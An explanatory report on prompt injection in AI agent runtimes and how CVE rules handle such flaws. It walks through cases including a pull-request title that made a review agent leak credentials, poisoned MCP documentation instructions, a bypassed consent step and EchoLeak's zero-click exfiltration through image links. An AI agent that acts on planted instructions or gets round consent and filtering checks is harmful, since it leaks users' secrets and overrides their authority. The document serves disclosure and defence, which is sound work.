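# Prompt injection in AI agent runtimes: can patches and CVE records keep up?

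## Agent runtimes, prompt injection and how software flaws are tracked

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model, in which text from an attacker makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. The term dates from 2022, and the problem has grown with AI agents, in which a model reads outside material and acts through tools such as a command line or an email account. The agent runtime is the software that feeds the model this material, holds its permissions and carries out its tool calls. Security teams track flaws in ordinary software through Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an international catalogue that gives publicly disclosed flaws their own identifiers. The catalogue, and the patches that usually accompany its entries, may not work as well for prompt injection.

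One example, from April 2026, involves Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks pull requests (proposed changes to a GitHub code repository) for security flaws. The researcher Aonan Guan wrote a pull request whose title contained instructions to the tool's model. The agent ran the commands in the title and posted their output, including credentials, in a public comment. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic confirmed the finding, gave it a critical severity rating of 9.4 and paid Guan $100. The company also changed its documentation, but it published no security advisory and assigned no CVE identifier. Vulnerability scanners rely on published records, so a customer still on the old version could scan its systems without finding the flaw.

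Other flaws of this kind have CVE identifiers. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* lists CVE-2026-54316 for a weakness in Claude Code that let prompt injection lead to remote code execution and stolen credentials. The CVE catalogue therefore covers at least some forms of prompt injection, and the difference between the two cases needs explaining.

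### The parts of an agent runtime

Sources differ in how they name and divide the parts of an agent. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) divides an agent into a model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, a set of tools, and the environment it runs in. In *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, Liu (2026) uses "harness" for nearly the whole runtime and separates eight layers, from the choice of model up to the interface through which a person can interrupt the work. For tracing an attack, it is enough to distinguish six parts.

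The **model** takes in text and produces text, including tool calls, which are structured requests that name a tool and the arguments to run it with. The **context** is everything the model receives at a given step: the developer's instructions, the user's request and the record of what has happened so far. **Tools** are programs that the runtime will run at the model's request, such as a shell, a browser or a mail client. **Credentials** are the keys, tokens and passwords that give those tools access to other systems. **Permission checks** determine whether a proposed call runs, fails or waits for a person's approval. For example, a user of Anthropic's products can let the agent read a calendar at any time but require approval before it sends an invitation. A **sandbox** limits the files and network addresses that a running tool can reach.

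These parts work in a loop, which *AttriGuard* (2026) sets out formally. At step $t$ the context is

$$H_t = (T_u, A_{1:t-1}, O_{1:t-1})$$

where $T_u$ is the user's task, the $A$ terms are the agent's earlier actions and the $O$ terms are its observations, meaning whatever the tools returned. The model, written as a policy $\pi$, then samples its next action, $A_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid H_t)$. The runtime carries out the action, adds the result to the context and calls the model again, until the model produces an answer with no tool call in it.

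An observation therefore stays in the context after the step that fetched it, unless the runtime trims or summarises the history. A sentence in a web page that the agent opened at step two can still affect what it does at step nine. The formula also includes a sampling step, so the same context can lead to different actions.

### One injection, step by step

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the malicious instruction into the ordinary user interface. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with cyber security agencies from the other four Five Eyes countries, gives an example. An insider asks a software-update agent to install a security patch on all machines and also to clean up the firewall logs. The insider is not in the privileged IT group, but the agent has broad write access and does both.

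*Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) describes three parties in an indirect attack: a user with a legitimate task, an agent working for that user, and an external source that the agent consults. The attacker controls some of the source's text and never uses the interface. The source has no authority to direct the agent, yet its text influences what the agent does.

Guan's pull request went through the runtime roughly as follows.

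1. Guan put instructions in the title. On many public repositories a stranger can open a pull request, so this step needs no special access.
2. GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, started the review agent. As SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* notes, the victim did not have to do anything.
3. The runtime built the context, which put the developer's instructions to review the code alongside the title.
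4. The model produced tool calls for the commands in the title.
5. The runtime ran them. It offered a tool that could execute commands, and no permission check stood in the way.
6. The commands ran in the same environment as an Anthropic API key and GitHub access tokens, so their output could include those secrets.
7. The agent put the output into its review, and the review went up as a public comment.

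Almost every part worked normally, since a review tool is meant to read titles and post comments. Guan told SecurityWeek that the injection "is not a bug; it is context that the agent is designed to process", and said the deeper fault was the decision to keep powerful tools and secrets in the runtime that handles untrusted input. Without the shell or the secrets, the same title could have spoiled a review, but the attacker could have stolen much less.

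*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) argues, against looser definitions, that an instruction inside external data is necessary for indirect prompt injection but not sufficient. The agent must also treat the instruction as authoritative and carry it out. The web can be full of hostile text without any particular product being at fault, so a flaw record has to describe a product that acts on such text.

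### Why instructions and data arrive together

Step four looks like SQL injection, which programmers learned to prevent long ago. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and a careless application passes them to the database, which runs them. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately so that the database cannot interpret the input as a command.

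David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that no equivalent exists for language models because of how they work. A runtime turns the developer's instructions, the user's request and the pull request title into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model predicts what comes next. Developers can mark where the outside text begins and train the model to give it less weight. But the markers are tokens too, and the training doesn't guarantee that the model will do this, whereas the database engine follows a fixed rule. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the security project OWASP, told a conference in June 2026 that models have no reliable mechanism for keeping privileged and unprivileged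 text apart.

For this reason David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Developers can usually remove the confusion in older software, but David C expects some to remain in a language model and advises against using one where the system cannot tolerate that.

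All of this concerns the model, and the model does not execute anything. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) builds its whole account on the gap between what outside text induces the model to propose and what the runtime authorises. It defines a violation at step $t$ as

$$\text{Violation}_t \triangleq \text{Execute}(c_t) \land \neg\,\text{Permitted}_U(c_t \mid X_{<t})$$

Here $c_t$ is the tool call the model proposes, $U$ is the user's request and $X_{<t}$ is the execution so far. A violation happens when a call reaches the real tool although neither the user's request nor the earlier legitimate steps authorise it. In this account, an attack succeeds when untrusted text induces such a call and the call has a real external effect. The attack fails if the model reads the planted text and proposes the call the attacker wanted, but the runtime refuses it.

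A runtime that refused every call influenced by outside text would also stop most useful work. Suppose a user asks an agent to find the quarterly report and send it to Alice. The agent learns the file's identifier only from a search result, so it must be able to act on that result. The same result may contain a request to send a copy to a stranger. The runtime needs some way to distinguish the identifier, which fills in a detail of the user's task, from the stranger's address, which adds a recipient the user never mentioned. *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, makes a similar division, in which the model may reason over untrusted text but authority to run high-impact tools should come from a separate policy channel.

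A security boundary is a limit that software enforces regardless of what the model produces. Sandboxes, permission checks and approval steps can all be boundaries if developers build them well. Poireault reports Fogel's warning that lists of pre-approved commands have sometimes made attacks easier because they already included the command the attacker needed. In other cases, Fogel warns, an agent's own output changed the limits of its sandbox. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes a system that checks permissions only once, at start-up, which lets an attacker exploit the outdated approval later. Engineers can find and correct faults like these in code or configuration. But when a model follows planted text while staying within its permissions, there may be no faulty code or configuration to correct.

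### An ordinary flaw from report to closure

The tracking system was developed for flaws that can be fixed. For example, versions 3.0 to 3.4 of a hypothetical invoicing program pass text from a search box directly to a database. A researcher notices the flaw and reports it privately to the vendor. The vendor's engineers reproduce the problem with the same input, find the line of code responsible and prepare version 3.5.

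The flaw now needs a CVE ID. A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) is an organisation, often the vendor itself, authorised to assign these IDs within a stated scope. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) define a vulnerability as an instance of one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. The CNA assigns an ID and publishes a CVE Record, which must name at least one affected product, describe the flaw, state its type or cause and point to a public reference. The record should also say which versions contain the fix. The CNA should publish it within 24 hours of making the ID public, and must do so within 72 hours. A vendor security advisory telling customers to move to version 3.5 can serve as the reference.

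CNAs normally classify the type of flaw using the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of error that make software vulnerable. SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89. Thousands of products have had that weakness, and a CVE ID identifies its occurrence in a particular product.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. The assessor answers set questions, including whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attack needs an account or a victim's click, and how much damage follows. Scores of 9.0 or higher count as critical. The base score does not reflect what a given organisation keeps on the affected machine.

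The record then passes to the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology runs. NVD analysts add what the record lacks, typically a CVSS score, a CWE type and the affected products and versions in a standard machine-readable format. Many scanners depend on this step, called enrichment. A scanner takes an inventory of installed software and compares it with the vulnerability data. If it finds a server with version 3.3 of the invoicing program, it produces an alert. The security team installs 3.5, scans again, perhaps repeats the researcher's test, and closes the ticket once the alert is gone.

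The Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV), a separate list kept by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), helps teams decide what to patch first. It contains flaws that attackers have used in practice. CISA adds a flaw only if it has a CVE ID, reliable evidence of exploitation and a clear remedy such as a patch, so even a frequently exploited flaw is left out if it has no CVE ID.

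### The assumptions behind the chain

The procedure requires a named product, but an agent's behaviour depends on a combination of parts that may come from different suppliers. Liu cites a benchmark in which one model, GPT-5.4, scored 48.4% inside the Claude Code runtime and 56.8% inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These scores measure competence and do not directly measure resistance to attack, but they make it doubtful that a record naming only the model, or only the runtime, would describe what fails. The customer's choice of tools and credentials also matters, and no supplier's version number covers it.

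Scanners also need a range of affected versions. They could have worked in Guan's case, where some customers had pinned their systems to a particular release of the GitHub integration and needed a warning about it. When an assistant runs on the vendor's servers, the customer has no installed version to check. Even when the runtime is on the customer's machine, the vendor can replace the model behind it without changing the runtime's version number.

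Prompt injection is also harder to reproduce than an ordinary software flaw. The invoicing program fails every time someone enters the right characters, but an agent samples its actions, so it may follow an injected instruction on one run and ignore it on the next. The Next Web reports that GitHub at first told Guan it could not reproduce his attack on its Copilot agent, and later paid him $500 for it. One failed attempt is weak evidence that an agent is safe, so a tester has to run the attack many times and report how often it works.

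A CNA can assign a CVE ID before a fix exists, but customers generally need a fix to close a ticket, and they expect it to end the problem. Version 3.5 of the invoicing program ends the problem by using a parameterised query in the right place. A patch to an agent runtime can too, when it repairs a broken boundary such as a permission check that allowed a command it should have refused. Other patches only make the model less likely to follow one form of attack. Google responded to Guan's report on its Gemini agent by adding protective instructions to the prompt and left the agent's tools unchanged, Guan told SecurityWeek. If the flaw had been given a CVE Record, a scanner would have reported the updated version as fixed, although an attacker who found a new wording could still have targeted the same tools.

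## What the CVE rules say about prompt injection

Customers can get misleading scanner results about a fix like Google's only after the flaw has a CVE Record, and a CNA decides whether to open one. Version 4.2.0 of the CNA Operational Rules, which took effect on 25 August 2026, has no clause on prompt injection, so CNAs have to apply clauses that the CVE Program wrote for products of every kind. Most of the clauses on what counts as a vulnerability use SHOULD (a recommendation) or MAY (a free choice) rather than MUST (an obligation), so two CNAs can decide differently about the same flaw without breaking the rules.

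### When an injection counts as a vulnerability

The Program's definition of a vulnerability includes conditions that let someone violate "an explicit or implicit security policy". The word "implicit" matters for agents because few vendors publish a rule that the title of a stranger's pull request must not make an agent run commands, but their customers would expect that rule to apply. A product can therefore have a vulnerability even when it works as its developers designed it.

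Under clause 4.1.2, a vulnerability should also have a security impact, such as giving the attacker more access. A planted sentence that only makes an agent write its summary in rhyme does not need a CVE ID. Guan's attack on Claude Code Security Review clearly had a security impact because it exposed credentials. Under clause 4.1.1, CNAs should also accept a supplier's own finding that its product has a vulnerability, and Anthropic's severity rating of 9.4 comes close to such a finding.

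Some agents are dangerous by default because they have shell access, can reach secrets and act without approval. Under clause 4.1.3, which the Program expanded in the August version, CNAs should treat insecure defaults as vulnerabilities, especially where the resulting behaviour would surprise users or is barely documented, and where the setting permits direct exploitation. A CNA may make an exception for a default that is consistently well documented and widely known. It should also not treat a well-documented settings change by an authorised user as a vulnerability.

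Under these exceptions, a vendor that ships a review agent with a shell and secrets can argue that no vulnerability exists just by adding a warning to run it only on trusted contributors' code. Anthropic changed its documentation after Guan's report, so a CNA now has more reason to decline to assign a CVE ID for the tool than it had in April. The argument is still weak when the warning is new, because the clause requires a default to be widely known as well as documented.

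Some runtimes pass outside text through a detector that looks for injected instructions, and nobody expects the detector to catch everything. Under clause 4.1.6, CNAs should not treat the ability to get past an "inherently imperfect" detection technique as a vulnerability. Otherwise an antivirus company would need a new record for every virus it missed. The clause makes exceptions for techniques that are fundamentally ineffective and for specific vulnerabilities in how a product implements a technique.

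The open-source program MoviePilot shows how an implementation can fail. Its agent checked shell commands against a list of dangerous ones, but the model could set the option that waived the check, and text on a web page could cause it to do so. The flaw is recorded as CVE-2026-77931. The other exception is harder to apply. Developers often write instructions in the prompt that tell the model to ignore commands in outside text. *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability* (Thacker, 2025) recommends doing this but warns that attackers can usually get round it. A CNA could call such a defence either imperfect or fundamentally ineffective, and a bypass may need an ID only in the second case.

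### Who decides, and how quickly

The CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the vendor, gets the first chance to assign an ID. Clause 4.2.1 limits this right once a flaw is public. If that CNA has announced in advance that it will not assign an ID, declines within 72 hours or does not answer in that time, the decision passes to a Root, an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs. The Root must determine whether a vulnerability exists. If one does, the Root must direct another CNA to assign an ID no later than 72 hours after learning of the refusal. That CNA may be a CNA of last resort, which handles flaws that no other CNA covers.

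A vendor that replies within 72 hours to say it is still investigating does none of these things, so the time limits are weaker than they seem. In a case the CVE Board (2026) discussed in January, a vendor did not at first accept that a reported issue was a vulnerability. A second CNA took up the dispute for the researcher and eventually published the record itself. The Board clarified that the 72-hour period for assignment starts only when someone has determined that a vulnerability exists. Disputes over prompt injection are usually about whether a vulnerability exists.

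For flaws that are not yet public, the August version separates two kinds of refusal. If the vendor denies that the vulnerability exists, the researcher has to go through the dispute process. If the vendor accepts the flaw but chooses not to assign an ID, the researcher can ask a CNA of last resort to do it, and a requester that is itself a CNA with the right scope can assign the ID directly. Guan's case in April looks more like the second kind, since Anthropic confirmed the finding and paid for it. A new confidentiality rule in the same version requires a CNA to offer a way to request an ID without terms that restrict assigning and publishing it. A CNA that doesn't do this loses its right to decide first. This could matter to researchers who report through bug bounty programmes.

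Clause 4.2.2 recommends publishing a flaw and assigning it a CVE ID when it could cause significant harm, or when anyone other than the supplier needs to act or assess the risk. The second condition applied to a GitHub integration, because customers who had pinned an old release needed to act. But the clause is only a SHOULD, so a vendor can stay silent without breaking a rule.

Clause 4.2.3 forbids a CNA to use the type of technology as the sole basis for its decision, so it may not refuse to assign a CVE ID merely because the product is an AI system. According to notes by the CVE Program (2024), presenters at a 2024 workshop summarised the rule as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!" The vendor can still refuse for another reason, for example that the behaviour has no security impact.

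Clause 4.2.7 recommends assigning an ID whether or not a fix exists, and CNAs should do so even for flaws in discontinued products that will never be fixed. This weakens the argument that prompt injection does not belong in the catalogue because nobody can fix it.

Under clause 4.4.3, a CNA that has made a good-faith effort and still cannot decide should err on the side of assignment, so that people at least have a name for the problem. Similarly, under the Program's pilot for AI companies, any public disclosure that meets the criteria should receive an ID (CVE Program), whatever its severity. However, at a meeting on 29 October 2025, members of the CVE Board (2025) worried about a rising number of poor or unconfirmed reports, including some produced with help from AI tools, and discussed asking for stronger evidence. Such a requirement could count against prompt injection reports, since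 the attacks do not succeed on every run.

### One ID or several

Thacker's main example is an assistant that summarises a user's email. An attacker sends a message with instructions in it, and the assistant follows them. The assistant can then leak the mailbox's private contents in three ways. It may include an image in the summary whose web address contains the stolen text, so that the browser sends that text to the attacker's server when it loads the image. It may email the summary to the attacker, or it may visit a web page with the text in the address.

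Each route needs its own repair. The developer can stop the application from loading images from unknown sites, require the user's approval for outgoing mail, and let the assistant open only addresses the user has supplied. Clause 4.2.11 recommends separate IDs for flaws that are independently fixable, meaning a developer can fix one without fixing another, so this assistant's flaws should have three IDs. Thacker complains that companies instead close such reports as duplicates because they all have "prompt injection" in the title.

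The three flaws get separate IDs because the developer has to close each route separately. Although they share one cause, and clause 4.1.10 recommends counting interdependent conditions as a single vulnerability, no single repair closes all three routes. One ID would be enough if the developer could make the model reliably ignore the attacker's email. If a CNA is unsure whether two flaws can be fixed independently, clause 4.2.12 recommends one ID, so uncertainty leads to fewer IDs here, the opposite of its effect on whether to assign one at all.

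Fixes can also be incomplete. Suppose a vendor responds to a report by adding protective instructions to the prompt, and someone later finds wording that bypasses them. Under clause 4.2.8, the CNA may treat the remaining insecurity as a new vulnerability or keep using the existing ID. Under 4.1.6, it might decide that the bypass is not a vulnerability.

How to treat a reworded attack that gets past a patch depends largely on how the CNA first described the flaw. If the record describes a filter that missed a certain kind of text, the new wording looks like another miss. If it describes an agent that lets strangers run commands, the new wording shows that the flaw remained after the update and that the record wrongly lists the updated version as fixed. The CNA should then correct the record, because the rules recommend updating records that contain material errors. The description that names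 the unauthorised action is therefore more useful to customers.

### Can anyone use a language model securely?

Clause 4.2.14 applies when a product is vulnerable because it uses the functionality or specification of another product. An agent runtime that calls a language model fits this description well. If there is a secure way to use the component, the CNA must assign an ID to each implementation it knows to be vulnerable. If not, it must assign a single ID. If the CNA is uncertain, it should assign separate IDs.

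In a hypothetical image format, files can contain a web address, and some viewers contact it without asking the user. Because a developer can support the format safely, each of those viewers has its own vulnerability and needs its own CVE ID. If the format required every viewer to contact the address without asking, no developer could comply safely, so the fault would lie in the format and one CVE ID would cover it.

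Suppose first that language models can be used securely with limits around them, like the ones Thacker recommends for the email assistant. The attacker's message may still influence the model's output, but the model cannot send anything without the user's approval. Each runtime that lacks such a limit then has its own vulnerability, with its own ID and fixed version, so a customer can act on the record.

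If no secure way exists, there would be one ID, and it is not obvious which product it would name. If the component is a particular model, the record would list that model and perhaps everything built on it. If the component is language models in general, the record would cover most of the industry. No release would fix the flaw, so a scanner that used the record would flag every agent and never clear the alert. The record might well be accurate, but customers would not learn from it which of their products to change.

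Thacker's exceptions suggest that both answers are right for different uses. He estimates that in about 95% of cases the real vulnerability is what the application lets the model do. His example of the remaining cases is an AI analyst that reads security logs and raises alerts. An attacker could write text into the logs that makes the model overlook a real intrusion. The harm is a wrong judgement, so the runtime has no tool call to refuse. A person could check every log entry, but then the company would not need the AI analyst. Thacker accepts that prompt injection is probably a vulnerability in its own right in such a product, and that developers can only reduce the risk.

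The choice under 4.2.14 therefore depends on how narrowly the CNA describes the functionality. Reading hostile email and proposing actions for a person to approve can be implemented reasonably securely, but it seems that judging hostile text without oversight can't be. Even an approval step is less reliable than a parameterised database query, which gives the same protection every time, because the person approving may check less carefully after dozens of requests in a day.

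### Two records

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data, makes it harder to decide which product is at fault. An MCP server provides the data or the tool, and an agent runtime connects to it and passes the results to a model. The protocol, the server, the runtime and the model may all come from different suppliers.

Context7 is an MCP server that gives coding agents documentation about software libraries. It had a feature for custom AI instructions, which it passed to agents without sanitizing. Eli Ainhorn of Noma Security found that an attacker could use this feature to add malicious instructions. When a developer's agent made a routine request for documentation, it would receive the instructions, send credentials from the developer's machine to the attacker and delete files. The record for this flaw, CVE-2026-75130, names Context7 as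 the affected product.

All the damage happens in the coding agent, though, and the server never touches the files. Fixing Context7 would stop this attack, but an agent that follows instructions from one server could follow them from another. The agent's developer could independently require approval before the agent deletes files or sends data out. Because there appears to be a secure way to use MCP results, each agent known to lack such protection would seem to need its own ID under 4.2.14, in addition to the server's. The same reasoning counts against a single ID for the protocol.

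The agent's developer can reasonably reply that someone had to connect Context7 to the agent. If the agent's documentation explains the risk of outside servers, connecting one was a well-documented change by an authorised user, and under 4.1.3, CNAs should not count that as a vulnerability. The reply is weaker if the documentation presents connecting a server as routine and does not mention that the server's text can direct the agent.

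A record for Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, a package of tools for building agents, has none of this ambiguity. One of the tools asks for a person's consent before running Python code. A crafted prompt could make the agent call that tool through another tool in the package, with a setting that turned off the consent step. The attacker could then run any Python code on the agent's host. Amazon fixed the flaw in version 0.8.5 and scored it 9.2 under CVSS 4.0.

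| | Strands Agents Tools | Context7 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE ID | CVE-2026-78379 | CVE-2026-75130 |
| Point of failure | Consent step before code runs | Custom instructions sent to agents without cleaning |
| Assigning CNA | Amazon, the supplier | VulnCheck, a security company |
| First public disclosure | No separate date in the record | 5 March 2026 |
| Publication of the record | 25 August 2026 | 18 August 2026 |
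| Affected versions | Before 0.8.5 | Up to and including 2.1.2 |
| Default status of other versions | Unaffected | Affected |

The last two rows make a practical difference. Strands 0.8.5 counts as safe under its CVE record, so a customer who installs it has a clear result. For Context7, the list of affected versions stops at 2.1.2, but any version outside the list is also affected by default. A scanner that reads only the list would clear version 2.1.3, while one that applies the default would flag it. The Context7 record also came more than five months after the public disclosure, and until then a scanner that relied on CVE data had nothing to match.

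The Strands patch also repairs the consent step, which software can enforce. An agent on version 0.8.5 can still read hostile text, and its model can still propose the attacker's code, but the consent step should work again. This is a good example of a CVE Record for prompt injection serving its usual purpose.

### How many records there are

Both records classify the flaw as CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*. This Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) entry covers products that build prompts from outside data in a way that keeps the model from distinguishing user input from the developer's instructions. CWE developed the entry from proposals by several contributors between 2023 and 2024 and places it under command injection.

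Few CVE records cite the Common Weakness Enumeration entry for prompt injection. One public database listed 29 in mid-November 2026, and another database's copy of the entry listed 19 a month earlier. Some of the difference may come from the databases themselves, but at least two of the 29 records date from November, after the earlier count.

The total is a poor measure of how many prompt injection flaws have CVE IDs. CWE's guidance restricts the entry to faults in how a product neutralises input while building a prompt. If the product drew on a third-party source it should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection", a different weakness type may be correct. Indirect injection is the main danger for agents, so a careful analyst could leave many of the most important cases out of the total.

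CNAs apply this guidance differently. GitLab used CWE-1427 for a flaw in how its software assembled an AI conversation, which let one user insert instructions that could run commands in another user's name. This flaw fits the definition closely. The database company VulDB classified a flaw in the coding agent DeepSeek-Reasonix as both CWE-1427 and CWE-349, which covers products that accept untrusted data along with trusted data. If VulDB had chosen only CWE-349, the record would not have appeared in the count. The MoviePilot record has "command injection" in its title and could easily have been classified under that type instead. Records published before CWE-1427 existed could not initially cite it.

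In *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, Maugeri (2025) tried to avoid this dependence on labels. He built a system of AI agents in which one part proposes a classification and another criticises it. He ran the system on about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025. It sorted them into those unrelated to AI, those in the AI supply chain and those about adversarial attacks on AI, then matched the last group to a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

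About 1.57% of the CVEs, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Two-thirds of these, 1.05% of the total, were traditional flaws in the AI supply chain. The adversarial group made up the other 0.52%, or about 670, and Maugeri found that such records had begun to increase in 2024. This is far more than 29, but the group covers more than prompt injection. Short CVE descriptions often omit how an attack worked, and Maugeri recommends that future studies add the full advisories and the related CWE entries. His results at least suggest that most AI-related records describe ordinary software flaws, which the catalogue handles well.

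### A weakness or a vulnerability?

A common view is that prompt injection is a weakness rather than a vulnerability. On this view, it belongs in CWE as a kind of error, and a CVE ID is appropriate only when a particular product lets an attacker do harm with it. Thacker takes a similar view, calling prompt injection a delivery mechanism and asking researchers to name the actual fault in their reports, for example "Unauthorized Email Sending via AI Agent".

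His friend Daniel Miessler disagreed a day later. *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?* (Miessler, 2025) compares the language model to the Pope, who is vulnerable when he walks through crowds of strangers, even if the job requires it and everyone accepts the risk. An application that has to read human language is likewise vulnerable. Miessler also fears that people who regard the problem as inherent will stop looking for designs that avoid it.

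He also compares prompt injection to SQL injection, which he says everyone calls a vulnerability. Both happen, he argues, because software confuses instructions with data. In his view, people should therefore call prompt injection a vulnerability too, to be consistent.

Miessler compares prompt injection to SQL injection and cites CWE-89, which describes a weakness. Prompt injection now has its own CWE entry too, but neither entry determines which products should get CVE IDs. Miessler is arguing about a system's total risk, and in that context he is right that a flaw matters whether or not anyone can patch it. A CNA has the narrower job of deciding which product to name and how many IDs to assign. Miessler accepts a similar limit for bug bounties, where he thinks researchers should demonstrate a specific attack and its impact.

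NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, from September 2025, compares AI models to databases in SQL injection attacks. When an attacker extracts data through a carelessly written web application, the database has worked as designed and the application is at fault. NVIDIA proposes that anyone who wants to assign a CVE ID to a model should ask whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific to that model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA expects the answer to be no in almost all cases, because any model with unrestricted access is open to the same families of attack. The exception is a model that someone has deliberately poisoned during training. Its weights contain a specific, reproducible backdoor, and an ID could help users find and remove them.

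The second question is a good one, and it shows why a single ID for all language models would be of little use. The first is less convincing, because insecure defaults also work as designed and the CVE rules still recommend IDs for them. The SQL comparison is also flawed, as David C pointed out and Miessler concedes in a note, because agents have no equivalent of the parameterised query. NVIDIA is still right about where to put the record, because the application's developer can limit what the model's output does. But the developer has to do more than the comparison with databases suggests.

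mbgsec's April 2025 blog post, *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, raises a more radical objection, to disclosure itself. It argues that a vendor who blocks one prompt and calls the problem fixed gives users a false sense of safety, since another prompt will soon work. It recommends treating injections like malware. Researchers share each new virus openly so that others can defend themselves, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows.

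Clause 4.1.7 of the CVE rules already makes a similar distinction by forbidding CNAs to treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability. A planted instruction resembles the malicious code, and the agent that carries it out is the product. The post objects to some disclosures, but it supports reports about an agent's architecture because vendors can make risky choices without noticing. Thacker and NVIDIA agree on that point, and none of the three would have reason to oppose a record like the one for Strands.

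Its description of prompt injection as a "design choice" is more troublesome, because a vendor could describe almost any missing approval step that way. Vendors do trade safety for power, and users should know when they do, but the CVE rules accept "design choice" as a defence only for defaults that are well documented and widely known.

The CVE Program has tried to write guidance on these questions. In December 2024 a CVE Board member warned that outside organisations might set the scope of AI-related CVEs if the Program did not (CVE Program, 2024). By the Board's meeting of 8 January 2025, the Program's AI Working Group was drafting a position. Like vendors, the group's members disagreed about which cases deserved a CVE ID, and a survey of them produced "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025).

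The draft became a playbook for organisations that release AI products. According to the CVE Board's minutes of 30 April 2025, the group planned to review a first version in May, along with a proposal to add AI tags to CVE Records. Such tags would have helped with the counting problem. The group presented its draft to the Board in October. According to the minutes of 1 October 2025, prompt injection was one of the draft's main subjects, and the group thought that most problems arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves, a view close to NVIDIA's. Members asked for a more precise distinction between vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploits, and had not decided whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post.

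The CVE Program does not appear to have published the playbook since. In July 2026 the CVE Program (2026) held a large online forum about AI, but it focused on the many flaws that AI tools find in other software, and the notes do not mention the playbook.

In the meantime, CNAs and projects set their own limits. The open-source agent project OpenClaw treats prompt injection alone as out of scope. VulnCheck, by contrast, assigned CVE-2026-126767 in November 2026 to a flaw in a chat assistant in OpsTree's REMS software. Logged-in users could prompt the assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. The main danger described in the record is that those instructions would help someone write further prompt injections.

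## Microsoft 365 Copilot and other hosted assistants: fixes made on the vendor's servers

Microsoft and OpenAI are both CNAs, but Microsoft assigns CVE IDs to serious flaws in services that run on its own servers, even when customers have nothing to do, while OpenAI generally does not do so for its own hosted services. These policies affect many prompt injection flaws, because vendors host many widely used assistants themselves and can change them for everyone at once, without an update for customers to install.

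### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions from their organisation's email, files and chats. It searches this material, puts passages that seem relevant into the model's context and writes an answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. Although only employees can use Copilot, anyone can email them, so a stranger's text can reach the context alongside confidential documents.

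In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, reported an attack on Copilot that they named EchoLeak. Ravia (2025) explains in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* that the attacker only had to send an email. It contained instructions to take the most sensitive information in the context and put it in the web address of an image. When an employee later asked a question that led Copilot to retrieve the email, Copilot included the image in its answer, and the browser leaked the information by loading the image, as in Thacker's email example. The employee did not have to open the email or click on anything.

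Microsoft had several defences against this. A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection, but the researchers had worded the instructions as if for the human recipient, and the email never mentioned an AI. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but the filter missed some ways of writing a link. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, so the data could leave through Microsoft's own servers. Copilot normally cites its sources, but the email included an instruction not to cite it.

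The link filter and the Teams service had ordinary faults. An engineer can extend the filter or take the service off the approved list, then test the result. The classifier is harder to repair because, as Ravia notes, the email looked much like a real message to an employee. The underlying problem was that an outsider's email could direct what Copilot did with internal documents. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation".

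In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) assess which of eight defences would have stopped the attack. They worked from public information and ran no experiments. They judge that four would have stopped the automatic leak: limits on permitted web addresses, a strict policy on what the browser loads, a controlled proxy for images, and human approval. They judge that marking outside text as untrusted would not have been enough by itself. Their assessment is plausible, since the first three defences control the browser's requests whatever the model writes. They also mention reports that Microsoft began stripping some links and images from outside content and added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications.

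Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system, although nobody has reported a real theft. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025) describes it as an extended variant of attacks that researchers had already shown in a dozen products. Ravia makes the narrower and more defensible claim that earlier attacks needed the user to point the assistant at a malicious page, or limited what the attacker could take, and that EchoLeak did neither.

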